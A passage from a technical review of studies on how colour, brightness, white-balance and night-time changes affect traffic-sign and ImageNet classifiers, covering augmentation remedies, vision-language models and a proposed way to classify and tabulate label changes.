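Temel and colleagues conclude that the first system relied heavily on colour and the other did not. But the first system's total failure may have another cause, since it also found no signs in rain and almost none in haze, and neither removes all colour. A wrong guess about the condition, or a contrast correction applied to a nearly empty saturation channel, could disable such a system whatever its networks had learned about colour. Feeding the decolorised frames straight to the locating network would distinguish between these explanations.

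Temel and colleagues also compared the competition results for filmed and computer-generated streets. Conditions that hurt detection in one tended to hurt it in the other, with an average rank correlation of 0.915 for recall and 0.781 for precision. They take this as a sign that simulator tests can predict reliability on similar real roads. But they altered both sets of videos with the same software filters, so the comparison tests only whether those filters affect detection similarly on real and simulated streets. It does not test whether an exposure filter has the same effect as a misjudged exposure in a real camera.

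### Training on altered pictures

If a classifier fails on overexposed or faded signs, an obvious remedy is to add such pictures to its training data, a method called data augmentation. The CURE-TSR team added 3,080 pictures to the 7,292 unaltered ones and retrained all seven classifiers. The results depended on where the extra pictures came from.

In one version, the pictures added to the training set were altered copies of the 20 largest training crops for each sign type. Average accuracy over the altered test pictures fell by 0.45 per cent. Temel and colleagues point out that the originals were already in the training set. The copies therefore added new conditions but no new signs, and 20 pictures of each type provide little variety. This is weak evidence against colour augmentation in general, because the usual practice is to alter every training picture at random.

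In another version, the added pictures came from the game engine, with 220 different pictures of each sign type. Accuracy rose in 72 of the 84 combinations of classifier and condition. The average gain was 2.12 per cent for darkening, 1.68 for decolorisation and 0.75 for overexposure. For the small neural network, the gains were 2.58, 3.23 and 0.54 per cent. Only video-encoding errors had a worse average result than overexposure, with a slight loss. The small gain for overexposure is consistent with the arithmetic above, because training can teach a classifier to use the detail that remains in a picture but cannot restore what clipping removed.

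The simulator pictures added new viewing angles, contrast and lighting as well as the altered conditions. The team did not include a version with unaltered simulator pictures, which would have shown how much of the gain came from variety alone. None of the added pictures contained haze, yet accuracy in haze rose by 2.22 per cent on average. Temel and colleagues attribute this to haze's similarity to blur and overexposure, which were among the added conditions, but the greater variety in the signs would also explain it.

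Training on mirror images did far more harm, lowering accuracy by 6.78 per cent. A no-parking sign has one diagonal bar and a no-stopping sign has two crossed bars, so a classifier trained on flipped no-parking signs learns a blend that resembles no stopping. Extreme colour augmentation carries a similar risk. Randomly rotating the hue of training pictures would train a classifier to treat blue and red discs as equivalent, although they have different meanings on German roads.

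### Learning what brightness does from real photographs

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, used photographs to learn what a lighting change looks like, rather than relying on a software filter built on someone's idea of it. For GTSRB, they used brightness thresholds to pick out groups of dark and bright pictures, then trained a network to translate pictures from one group into the style of the other. The network, an existing design called MUNIT, separates what a picture shows from how it looks. Eight numbers between 0 and 1 control the look, so a single dark sign can yield many different bright versions.

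The classifier then trains on the translated pictures as well as the originals. In the ideal form of the method, the training looks for the classifier settings *w* that do best when every picture appears in its most damaging version:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(G(x_j,\delta),\,y_j;\,w\big)$$

Here *G* is the translator, $\delta$ the eight numbers, $\Delta$ their permitted range, and $\ell$ a penalty that grows as the classifier gets worse at predicting the true label $y_j$. Finding the exact maximum is too hard, so the team tried three approximations. One draws several random settings and keeps those with the highest penalty, another adjusts the settings in small steps to raise the penalty, and the simplest trains on all the random versions without looking for the worst.

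Neither the translator nor the classifier had access to test pictures. The translator learned from training pictures of both the dark and the bright group, but it did not need their labels. The method therefore requires existing photographs taken in the condition that will cause problems. These are easy to collect for bright sunlight but harder for an unusual camera fault.

Robey and colleagues report gains of up to 20 to 30 percentage points over other classifiers under natural changes of condition. These are the largest gains across a range of datasets and conditions, including snow, and do not measure the effect of brightness on road signs specifically. Comparing dark and bright photographs is also less controlled than applying a filter. In GTSRB each physical sign contributes a run of 30 pictures, so the dark group will contain different signs, streets and weather from the bright group.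 A classifier trained on one group and tested on the other is affected by all of these differences, and the translator may learn to reproduce some of them.

Robey and colleagues report that reusing a translator on a dataset it was not trained on also made classifiers more robust to the same kind of change. A translator that learned brightness changes from German signs might therefore help with signs from elsewhere.

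### Slight shifts in the colour of stop signs

Research on deliberate attacks includes a test of much smaller changes. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation*, Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a colour extractor to work alongside an ordinary sign classifier. The extractor uses fixed rules rather than a trained network. It finds the sign in the picture, matches each of the sign's pixels to the nearest hue among red, yellow and blue, and takes a weighted vote on the sign's colour. If the classifier predicts a blue sign but the extractor outputs red, the system can flag the picture for a person to check.

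To test the extractor, the team raised or lowered one or more colour channels by 8 levels out of 255 across the whole picture, producing a faint tint or a slight change in brightness. About 75 per cent of the 3,021 stop-sign pictures kept the same colour result throughout. The result could change for the other 750 or so. Many of these were very dark, some had a bluish cast from poor lighting, and others were so blurred that the extractor could not find the sign properly.

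Hue depends on the differences between channels, and in a dark photograph those differences are small. Suppose a camera applies a mild cool tint that multiplies red by 0.9 and blue by 1.1. A well-lit red pixel at (200, 40, 40) becomes (180, 40, 44), and its hue moves by less than 2 degrees. A dark, slightly bluish pixel from the same kind of sign, at (30, 22, 28), becomes (27, 22, 31). No channel changes by more than 3 levels, but the hue moves from 315 to about 273 degrees, and the nearest of the three colours changes from red to blue.

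The extractor uses only colour, whereas a sign classifier can also rely on the octagon and the lettering, so the 25 per cent is not an estimate of how often such classifiers change their labels. The result does show that colour is least reliable in dark and bluish photographs, and a test of natural tints on sign classifiers should include many of these. Eykholt and colleagues found that adding the extractor as a safeguard left accuracy on GTSRB unchanged at 97.51 per cent, and that it caught over 93 per cent of attacks that turned a stop sign into a blue or yellow one. In poor light, though, a false reading of "blue" would contradict a correct "stop" label and raise a false alarm.

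### Sign classifiers on real night-time photographs

For *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) collected 11,016 street photographs in six districts of India, nearly all at night, using a cheap action camera and several smartphones. They labelled 14,044 signs in 41 classes, including classes for advertisements and damaged signs.

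In one experiment, the researchers trained each of three sign classifiers on daytime pictures from an earlier Indian dataset, on night pictures, or on an equal mixture of the two. They then tested the classifiers on night-time crops of eight sign types that appear in both datasets. The table shows the percentage of signs that each classifier labelled correctly.

| Classifier | Trained on day | Trained on both | Trained on night |
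|---|---|---|---|
| Network published with the daytime data | 71.6 | 92.5 | 96.4 |
| YOLO-TS | 71.8 | 93.9 | 96.9 |
| LENS-Net | 83.7 | 89.0 | 93.0 |

The classifiers trained on daytime pictures mislabelled between 16 and 28 per cent of the signs photographed at night, a far larger effect than software darkening had in CURE-TSR. LENS-Net, Mishra and Lone's own system, did best. It uses CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions, and adds explicit estimates of a sign's shape and colour. It was less accurate than the other two when night pictures were available for training, so its advantage is in handling conditions it was not trained on.

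Darkness probably did not cause the whole gap. The night pictures contain headlight glare, motion blur and sensor noise, and they come from different cameras and roads than the daytime set. The night-trained classifiers also had an advantage in the test, because pictures of the same physical sign could appear in both the training and test portions. Mishra and Lone balanced the portions by class, which does not by itself prevent this overlap.

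Tests on finding signs in whole scenes suggest that correcting the exposure is not enough to make a detector trained on daytime pictures work at night. LENS-Net's detector includes a small component that chooses a brightness, gamma and sharpening correction for each picture. After training on daytime data, the detector scored only 5.9 per cent at night on a standard measure of detection quality, about the same as the 5.3 per cent for YOLO-TS, which has no such component. When the training data included night pictures, both scored above 90 per cent. In the daytime-only test, the component had also learned from daytime pictures, so its training may never have required the corrections that a night scene needs.

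The same collection allows a cleaner comparison because it includes 1,012 daytime pictures from the same routes, taken with the same kinds of camera. Mishra and Lone offer these pictures for research on translating images between day and night. Testing one classifier on matching signs from the day and night sets would remove the differences in roads and equipment, although glare, blur and noise would still vary with the light.

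## Controlled tests on general-purpose pretrained classifiers

Tests of pretrained classifiers under colour changes mostly use ordinary photographs from ImageNet. Only 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures are in the "street sign" class. The large tests report averages over all classes, so applying their figures to road signs is an inference.

### Thirty-six networks under random colour changes

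Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) made the widest recent comparison, in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They tested 36 networks on the whole ImageNet validation set, randomly changing the hue, saturation, contrast or brightness of each picture, one property at a time. The networks include CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; SigLIP, a Google variant of CLIP; and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone.

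The score is the share of correctly labelled pictures that the network mislabels after the colour change. Zimmerli and colleagues call this the attack success rate, although they did not search for colour settings that cause errors. The table gives the rate in per cent for seven of the networks, with network and training-set sizes in millions.

| Network | Learned numbers | Training pictures | Hue | Saturation | Contrast | Brightness |
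|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 1.2 | 14.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 151 | 400 | 27.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 20.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (DFN-5B) | 986 | 5,000 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| SigLIP 2, base | 375 | 22,000 | 14.1 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 11.9 |
| SigLIP 2, SO400 | 1,136 | 22,000 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| DINOv2, small | 23 | 142 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
| DINOv2, giant | 1,140 | 142 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

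The best recent networks make far fewer of these errors than ResNet-50, but the small OpenAI version of CLIP, which is also newer, did worse than ResNet-50 on all four properties. It was also correct on only 59.6 per cent of the unaltered pictures, compared with 80.0 per cent for ResNet-50, so it may have had more pictures for which its top two labels scored almost equally. The original ResNet-50 scored 76.1 per cent, which suggests that the team used a later version with improved training.

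None of the four ranges is small. The hue can shift to any point on the colour wheel, which makes this the least natural of the four changes. The study multiplies saturation by a random factor from 0.1 to 1.9, and at 0.1 the picture is almost grey. The contrast change multiplies all pixel values by a factor from the same range, so it is more like a change of exposure than its name suggests. The study describes the brightness change as adding an amount to every pixel but gives the range as a factor from 0.3 to 1.7, so the size of the change in pixel levels is unclear.

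Only about 11 per cent of the random saturation factors fall within a tenth of the original value, and fewer than 3 per cent of the hue shifts are within 5 degrees, so the averages mostly reflect strong changes. ResNet-50's average failure rate for saturation is 2.3 per cent, but its rate among the slight changes could be anywhere from zero to about 21 per cent. The study does not measure that rate, though it is much more likely to be below the average, because failures usually become more common as a change gets stronger. Each picture also received only one random setting per property, so the results do not show how many pictures would fail at least once in 100 versions.

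### Data size, data quality and model size

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a line to the overall failure rates of the 36 networks. With *D* as the number of training pictures, the average rate in per cent is

$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} D$$

Ten times more data therefore goes with a failure rate about 3.2 percentage points lower. A similar fit for the number of learned numbers, *P*, gives a drop of 13.4 points for each tenfold increase. Large networks tend to have large training sets, however (the correlation is 0.59), so the team also fitted both together:

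$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} P$$

For a given model size, ten times more data lowers the rate by less than half a point. These equations average six kinds of alteration: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, objects cut out and placed on new backgrounds, ImageNet-C, and a set of drawings and other artistic versions of objects. They therefore cannot predict failure rates for colour alone.

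The colour results for individual networks show the same pattern. The four sizes of DINOv2 were all trained on the same 142 million pictures. Their average failure rates over the four colour properties were 4.9, 3.2, 2.0 and 1.9 per cent, from smallest to largest. More training data made almost no difference to BEiTv2, another recent network. A version trained on 14 million pictures averaged 4.0 per cent, and one of the same size trained on 1.2 million averaged 4.1 per cent.

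The choice of training pictures seems to matter more than their number. One large CLIP design averaged 10.3 per cent after training on 400 million pictures from the MetaCLIP collection, and 9.3 per cent after training on 2.5 billion. It averaged 6.5 per cent after training on 2 billion pictures from DFN, a collection filtered for quality. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite DINOv2's success with a relatively small, curated collection as evidence that data quality matters. This evidence is weaker because DINOv2 differs from CLIP and SigLIP in its training method as well as its data.

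A further experiment suggests that networks need to see varied colours during training. The team retrained ResNet-50 on pictures covered by translucent coloured patterns. The retrained network handled patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations much better, but the improvement carried over poorly to new colours.

### Brightness in steps of ten per cent

An older test used the small steps that the 2025 comparison lacks. In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) took 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each class, and made 24 altered versions of each, 1.2 million in total. They multiplied every pixel value by a factor from 0.5 to 2.9, in steps of 0.1, and capped the results at 255. They then ran six pretrained networks on the pictures. The table gives the accuracy of three of these networks in per cent, with each factor converted to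 approximate stops of exposure.

| Factor | Stops | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.2 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 58.3 |
| 0.8 | −0.7 | 85.0 | 82.1 | 69.6 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 85.5 | 82.1 | 70.9 |
| 1.0 (original) | 0 | 85.8 | 82.2 | 71.6 |
| 1.1 | +0.3 | 85.3 | 81.6 | 71.0 |
| 1.2 | +0.6 | 84.4 | 80.9 | 70.0 |
| 1.4 | +1.1 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 66.0 |
| 2.0 | +2.2 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 48.6 |
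| 2.9 | +3.4 | 53.9 | 53.2 | 28.5 |

A small brightness change of 10 per cent in either direction moves a white pixel at 220 by 22 levels, as much as the mild warm tint described earlier. None of the six networks lost more than 0.8 points from this change, and GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, gained slightly from darkening. ResNet-50 lost about 3 to 4 points with one extra stop of exposure. At the brightest setting, losses ranged from 23 points for GoogLeNet to 43 for AlexNet.

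Brightening the images reduced accuracy more than darkening them by the same number of stops. Doubling the pixel values lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 14 points, and halving them lowered it by about 6. The likely reason is clipping, as with the overexposed signs in CURE-TSR.

These figures probably understate the effect on new photographs. AlexNet labelled 71.6 per cent of the unaltered pictures correctly, compared with only 56.5 per cent of ImageNet's validation set, and the other networks were also unusually accurate. Many of the pictures therefore probably came from the training set. Networks tend to have larger margins on pictures they were trained on, so the same brightness change would change fewer labels.

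The study also reports only accuracy. ResNet-50's loss of about 0.5 points at a factor of 1.1 is a net loss of 235 correct labels out of 50,000. At least 235 labels must have changed, and the number could be several times higher, because newly correct labels offset newly wrong ones in the accuracy figure.

Hu and colleagues also tested three improved versions of ResNet-50, all of which did better than the ordinary network. The version trained with AugMix, which blends distorted copies of pictures, was more accurate than one with an improved training recipe up to a brightness factor of 1.4, the range that matters most for slight changes. For brighter pictures, it was less accurate.

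### Coloured overlays and a photographed street sign

Two members of the same team had already tested tints in Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They blended each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures with 27 plain colours, which made 1.35 million altered pictures, and ran the same six networks. The colours are all the combinations of 0, 127 and 255 in the three channels. With an overlay at 40 per cent opacity, a pixel value *v* and an overlay value *c* combine as

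$$v' = 0.6\,v + 0.4\,c$$

A pure green overlay turns the stop-sign red (200, 40, 40) into an olive (120, 126, 24) and the white lettering (220, 220, 220) into a light green (132, 234, 132). Some channels change by almost 90 levels, about four times as much as under the mild warm tint. The sign would still be legible, but the change is not small, and daylight rarely produces such a strong green.

ResNet-50 was correct on 85.8 per cent of the original pictures, 51.7 per cent of those with a pure green overlay and 49.3 per cent of those with magenta. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 71.6 to 11.6 per cent under green. GoogLeNet was the least affected, losing at most 12 percentage points under any colour.

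Every overlay reduces contrast by 40 per cent, so comparing the neutral and coloured ones isolates the effect of the tint. ResNet-50 loses 3 to 6 points under the black, grey and white overlays and 10 to 37 under the 24 coloured ones. Most of the loss under strong colours therefore comes from the tint rather than the reduced contrast.

Hu and Shi give two accuracies for ResNet-50 with a 40 per cent black overlay, 82.7 per cent in one table and 72.0 in another. The higher figure is more likely to be right. The overlay multiplies every pixel value by 0.6, as does one of the settings in the brightness study, where ResNet-50 scored 82.8 per cent. For each of the other five networks, the overlay and brightness results agree to within half a point.

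The second table compares ResNets with 18 to 152 layers. Under a green overlay, the 18-layer network lost 35 points and the 152-layer network lost 27, even though it started from a higher accuracy. Hu and Shi nevertheless conclude that deeper networks are not significantly more robust to colour. If the table is reliable for comparing depths, it agrees with the 2025 finding that larger networks cope better.

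Hu and Shi also photographed a real street sign with translucent coloured filters over the camera. ResNet-50's labels for the photographs included "scoreboard" and "coral reef". This is direct evidence that a strong tint can make an off-the-shelf classifier mislabel a real street sign. However, the demonstration used only a few pictures and deliberately coloured filters, so it does not show how often the label changes or what a mild tint would do.

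### How a camera's white-balance error differs from colour jitter

White-balance errors have a more plausible physical cause than coloured overlays. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) studied images that looked as if the camera had used the wrong white-balance setting. They point out that people often discard strongly tinted photographs, so collections gathered from the web contain mostly correct colours. A network trained on such a collection is therefore exposed to few white-balance errors.

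Colour jitter, the usual way of adding variety to training pictures, randomly shifts or scales each colour channel, or the hue, saturation and value, and can produce green skin or purple grass. A real white-balance error begins with the wrong gains on the raw light measurements. The camera then adjusts colours and remaps brightness in ways that depend on the picture. If it only applied a simple power curve, a wrong gain would still be a single factor per channel in the finished photograph. The other steps make dark reds, bright reds and greys shift by different amounts.

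Afifi and Brown imitated this process using 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten versions rendered from the raw data. The ten versions combine five settings for the colour of the light, from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin, with two styles of camera processing. For each correct photograph and version, the researchers fitted a formula that maps one set of colours to the other:

$$\begin{pmatrix}R'\\G'\\B'\end{pmatrix} = M\,\big(R,\ G,\ B,\ RG,\ RB,\ GB,\ R^2,\ G^2,\ B^2\big)^{\mathsf T}$$

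The table of coefficients *M* has three rows and nine columns. The squares and products let the shift depend on the original colour, which a single factor per channel cannot do. To alter a new picture, the program finds the 25 reference photographs with the most similar mix of colours and averages their coefficients, giving more weight to closer matches.

Afifi and Brown made ten versions of each colour picture in ImageNet's validation set, 491,010 in all, and ran six pretrained networks on them without retraining. The drop in accuracy ranged from 10.2 points for VGG-19 to 11.2 for AlexNet, and was 11.1 for ResNet-50. The changes are natural in that a camera could produce them, but many are not small, and Afifi and Brown describe the tints as strong. One of the five settings is usually close to the correct one, so the average includes both mild and severe errors. The worst settings must have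 reduced accuracy by more than the average and the mildest by less, but Afifi and Brown do not report the loss for each setting.

### Two remedies for wrong white balance

Afifi and Brown tested two ways to handle white-balance errors: augmentation, which adds realistic simulated errors to the training pictures, and correction, which removes the tint before classification. Retraining on ImageNet would have taken too much computing, so they used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. They trained a small network called SmallNet from scratch and adapted a pretrained AlexNet to the ten classes.

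AlexNet's accuracy fell from 93.3 per cent on unaltered pictures to 79.7 per cent on pictures with simulated colour errors. Training with realistic errors raised the latter figure to 88.9 per cent, compared with 87.2 for random shifts of the colour channels and 86.4 for jitter in HSV, but slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, to 92.6 per cent. The comparison gives realistic augmentation an advantage, because the same program made both the training and the test errors.

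A second test avoids that problem. The researchers collected 518 raw photographs containing objects from the ten classes and rendered them with Adobe Camera Raw, software that closely reproduces a camera's processing. This gave 15,098 test pictures, some with correct white balance and some with incorrect white balance. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test pictures | Remedy | AlexNet | SmallNet |
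|---|---|---|---|
| Correct white balance | None | 79.2 | 46.7 |
| Wrong white balance | None | 73.4 | 40.4 |
| Wrong white balance | HSV jitter in training | 77.1 | 46.2 |
| Wrong white balance | Random channel shifts in training | 77.9 | 47.5 |
| Wrong white balance | Realistic errors in training | 78.8 | 49.6 |
| Wrong white balance | Correction of test pictures | 77.2 | 46.1 |
| Wrong white balance | Correction of training and test pictures | 78.4 | 49.2 |

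Realistic colour augmentation recovered nearly all of AlexNet's loss, and random channel shifts came within a point of that result, so training with unrealistic colours is much better than training with no colour variation. Correcting the colours of the test pictures recovered about two-thirds of the loss for AlexNet and nine-tenths for SmallNet. This is the only one of these remedies that leaves the network unchanged, which makes it the natural choice for off-the-shelf classifiers. The correction method must be designed for finished photographs, because a simple correction with one factor per channel did not work well.

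There are no figures for either remedy on road signs. A close-up of a sign may be almost entirely red or blue, and a correction method that relies on the mix of colours in the image could mistake the sign's own colour for a tint. This is less likely with a whole street scene, which contains a wider range of colours.

### CLIP-type models and labels in words

CLIP-type models do not have a fixed list of labels. The user writes the labels, and the model converts the picture *x* and each label *y* into lists of numbers, written $\phi_I(x)$ and $\phi_T(y)$. It chooses the label whose list is most similar to that of the picture:

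$$f(x) = \arg\max_{y}\ \operatorname{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(y)\big)$$

CLIP converts the picture and each label the user supplies into lists of numbers, then picks the label whose list most closely matches the picture's. Users can therefore have it choose between "stop sign" and "yield sign", which a classifier limited to ImageNet's 1,000 labels can't do. A tint changes only the picture's list, and the top label changes if another label becomes a closer match. Adding closely related labels usually narrows the margin between the top two, so the rate of label changes depends on the labels the user writes as well as the model.

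Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, compared CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN, a similar Google model, on six kinds of picture, including traffic pictures. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to choose alterations suited to each kind, and its choices consistently included brightness and contrast. For pictures without known labels, the main measure was how often a model labelled the altered picture differently from the original.

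CLIP was the most robust model overall and ALIGN the least, and larger versions of CLIP generally did better. The traffic pictures come from KITTI, a collection recorded for research on self-driving cars. The team cropped them to single objects and sorted them into cars, people, trams and trucks. The ranking is weak evidence of how these models handle tinted road signs, because there is no sign class and the overall results combine colour changes with other alterations such as rotation.

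*Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) shows that CLIP can rely heavily on an object's usual colour. The researchers searched the web for pictures of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable in nine colours, such as purple lemons, and removed irrelevant results. An older version of CLIP, built on a ResNet-50, correctly classified 81.0 per cent of ordinary pictures and 51.3 per cent of the unusually coloured ones. Adding descriptions of visual attributes raised these figures to 85.6 and 55.1 per cent, but the gap remained about 30 points.

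The two sets contain different photographs, so comparing them does not test whether changing a photograph's colours changes its label. The unusual pictures may also differ from the ordinary ones in style or background, and a purple lemon is much further from its expected colour than a stop sign in warm evening light. The result still suggests that CLIP would have trouble with a sign whose colour had shifted towards that of another type, but the study included no such sign.

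### Vision-language models that answer questions

In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how colour changes affect 32 vision-language models. They used 493 pictures with questions whose answers do not depend on colour, such as how many objects there are. They made nine recoloured versions of each picture by rotating the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees in the whole picture, the object relevant to the question, or the largest unrelated area.

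A model is scored as correct on a picture only if it answers correctly for the original and all nine versions of it. Larger models did better. InternVL2.5 scored 52.3 per cent with about 1 billion parameters, 69.8 per cent with 8 billion and 83.0 per cent with 26 billion. Qwen2.5-VL scored 63.7 per cent with 3 billion and 74.4 per cent with 7 billion. Asking models to reason in steps before answering also helped.

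This strict score depends on both general ability and sensitivity to colour. A model that miscounts the objects in the original picture fails even if it gives the same wrong answer all ten times. The failure rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of pictures for which recolouring turned a right answer into a wrong one. For the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2.5, that limit is 17 per cent.

The hue rotations are also far outside the natural range and would turn a red stop sign yellow-green, cyan or violet. For most pictures, a 2025 model could still answer correctly on all nine versions, which suggests that recognising and counting objects can survive very large colour changes. Reading a road sign is a different task because the sign's colour carries part of the message. Newer models have since replaced those in the test. The 2026 results for Qwen3-VL-8B under exposure and white-balance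 changes are not directly comparable because they count every changed answer and use harder questions.

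## Which wrong labels appear

When a tint changes a classifier's label for a photograph of a road sign, the new label may refer to another sign, another object in the scene, the same thing under a different name, or something absent from the picture. These four categories were devised for this report. Studies of colour changes mostly report error rates and rarely list the wrong labels, so nearly all the examples here come from unaltered photographs. A colour change probably leads to many of the same confusions between labels, but this is an inference.

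### Four kinds of new label

A classifier can switch from one sign to another only if its labels include several sign types. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, report that networks such as AlexNet often mistook a 20 speed limit for a 70 limit, and a school crossing for a cycle crossing. The signs in each pair have the same outline and colours and differ only in the number or picture in the middle. Overexposure might cause these confusions by washing out the number or picture, but it is not obvious that a tint would.

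In ordinary photographs, classifiers often switch to the label of another object in the scene. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) give the example of a picture that contains an ox, a barn and a fence but is labelled only "ox" in ImageNet. They sorted the errors of 962 classifiers by cause and found that such missing labels explained up to 60 per cent of a classifier's apparent errors. A street scene with a sign, a traffic light and a pole also contains several objects that a classifier could label.

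Some ImageNet labels overlap in meaning, although the organisers intended no category to contain another. "Tusker", an animal with tusks, covers every African elephant, and "laptop" and "notebook" name the same machine. A classifier may also pick a closely related object, such as "cornet" for a French horn. The label list has no second name for a street sign, so in road scenes this kind of label change should mostly affect other objects, such as cars.

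The last kind of wrong label is for something that is not in the picture. Peychev and colleagues give the example of a person in a ski mask in front of mountains, whom a classifier labelled "ski" although the picture contains no skis. The only example in this group caused by a colour change comes from Hu and Shi, who photographed a street sign through coloured filters. The wrong labels for the sign included "scoreboard", which at least describes a panel with writing on it, and "coral reef", which has no such connection.

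Many errors fit more than one explanation, so the automatic method used by Peychev and colleagues always chose the least serious one. Human experts had explained 378 errors made by one large network. They attributed 242 (64 per cent) to confusion between very similar classes and 52 (14 per cent) to things that often appear together. The automatic method left 62 of the 378 unexplained and matched the experts' explanations for 73 per cent of the rest. A tester could sort label changes in a similar order, checking for synonyms and other visible objects before concluding that the new label refers to nothing in the picture.

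### Background cues

The background often causes a classifier to name an object that is absent. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) from 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. They discarded a picture if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15 per cent confidence. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and chose clear pictures by hand. They kept 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, labelled about 2 per cent of ImageNet-A correctly, while the team estimates human accuracy at about 90 per cent.

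After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, the team concluded that classifiers associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Training links a whole picture to one label, so anything that often appears alongside an object can become evidence for it. A tint changes the background as well as the sign. A colour cast like that in underwater photographs might therefore explain why a classifier labels a street sign "coral reef", though the label alone cannot confirm this.

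The pictures in ImageNet-A were selected because classifiers failed on them, so the dataset does not show how often background cues mislead a classifier. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) also estimates that at least 433 of the 7,500 pictures in ImageNet-A have an incorrect label.

Recent networks still depend on context. Volkov and colleagues cut 96,051 tight crops around individual objects in ImageNet's validation pictures. EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers, fell from 91.4 per cent on whole pictures to 58.0 per cent on the crops, and the vision-language model Gemma 4 fell from 75.4 to 59.7 per cent. Lost context explains only part of the drop, because many of the cropped objects are also small. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) generated pictures that combine features of the true class and a wrong one. These pictures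 misled classifiers they were not designed to target more often than pictures made by earlier methods did, as one would expect if different networks learn the same misleading cues.

### A table of original and new labels

To see how the labels change, a tester can make a table with a row for each label given to the original photographs and a column for each label given to the altered versions. In this invented example, 40 road photographs have 25 tinted versions each. The classifier labels 24 of the originals "street sign", 12 "traffic light" and 4 "pole".

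| Original label | Street sign | Traffic light | Pole | Minivan | Coral reef | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 540 | 36 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 600 |
| Traffic light | 21 | 270 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 300 |
| Pole | 10 | 5 | 85 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The label stays the same in 895 of the 1,000 versions and changes in 105. If $N_{ij}$ is the number of versions that go from label *i* to label *j*, the rate of that change is

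$$T_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{\sum_k N_{ik}}$$

Changes from "street sign" to "traffic light" outnumber the reverse by 36 to 21, but their rate is slightly lower, at 6 per cent compared with 7. The tester should record how many photographs contribute to each cell, because two photographs could account for all 36 changes.

An ordinary confusion matrix has the true label in its rows, so it does not show which label the classifier assigned before the colour change. Transition tables, which compare the labels assigned before and after the change, would show this. Separate tables for originals classified correctly and incorrectly would also show whether the first label was right. Separate tables for warmer, cooler, brighter and darker versions would show whether a wrong label appears only when the colour changes in one direction.

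With all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the table has a million cells, nearly all empty, so the tester would normally group the new labels into the four kinds. Someone must then list the objects in each photograph, because a change to "traffic light" counts as a switch to another object only if the scene contains a traffic light, and otherwise as a switch to something absent.

### Brief flips and lasting changes

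The table doesn't show the order of the altered versions, which matters in a brightness sequence. In the earlier example of eleven increasingly bright pictures, the labels were S S S S T S S T T T T, where S is "street sign" and T is "traffic light". An ordinary classifier labels each picture independently, so reversing the sequence would not change any picture's label. The lone T therefore marks a narrow band of brightness in which "traffic light" scores higher, and the final four Ts mark a change that lasts to the end of the tested range.

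Suppose the sequence covers one stop of exposure in steps of a tenth of a stop. The band around the lone T is less than 0.2 stops wide, because the pictures on both sides are labelled S, while the final run covers at least 0.3 stops. A tester could call a change brief if the original label returns within 0.2 stops, and lasting if the new label covers more than 0.2 stops and continues to the end. The limit should be a width in stops rather than a number of pictures, because finer steps would put more pictures into the same band. If a change begins at the last picture, the tester has to extend the range to classify it.

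A system that combines labels over several video frames could remove many brief flips, but it would adopt a label change that lasts. Some sequences show neither pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues show frames of a swimming alligator in which the label jumps erratically between unrelated classes, although the picture changed there because the animal moved, not because the colours shifted.

### Changes between two valid labels

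Suppose every photograph in the invented table shows a sign, a traffic light and a pole, but no minivan. The classifier mislabels 429 of the 1,000 altered versions if only "street sign" counts as correct, but 15 if any visible object counts. The number of label changes is 105 either way, and most are from one visible object to another.

The more generous count is known as ReaL accuracy. If $L_i$ is the set of valid labels for picture *i*, it is

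$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\big(f(x_i)\in L_i\big)$$

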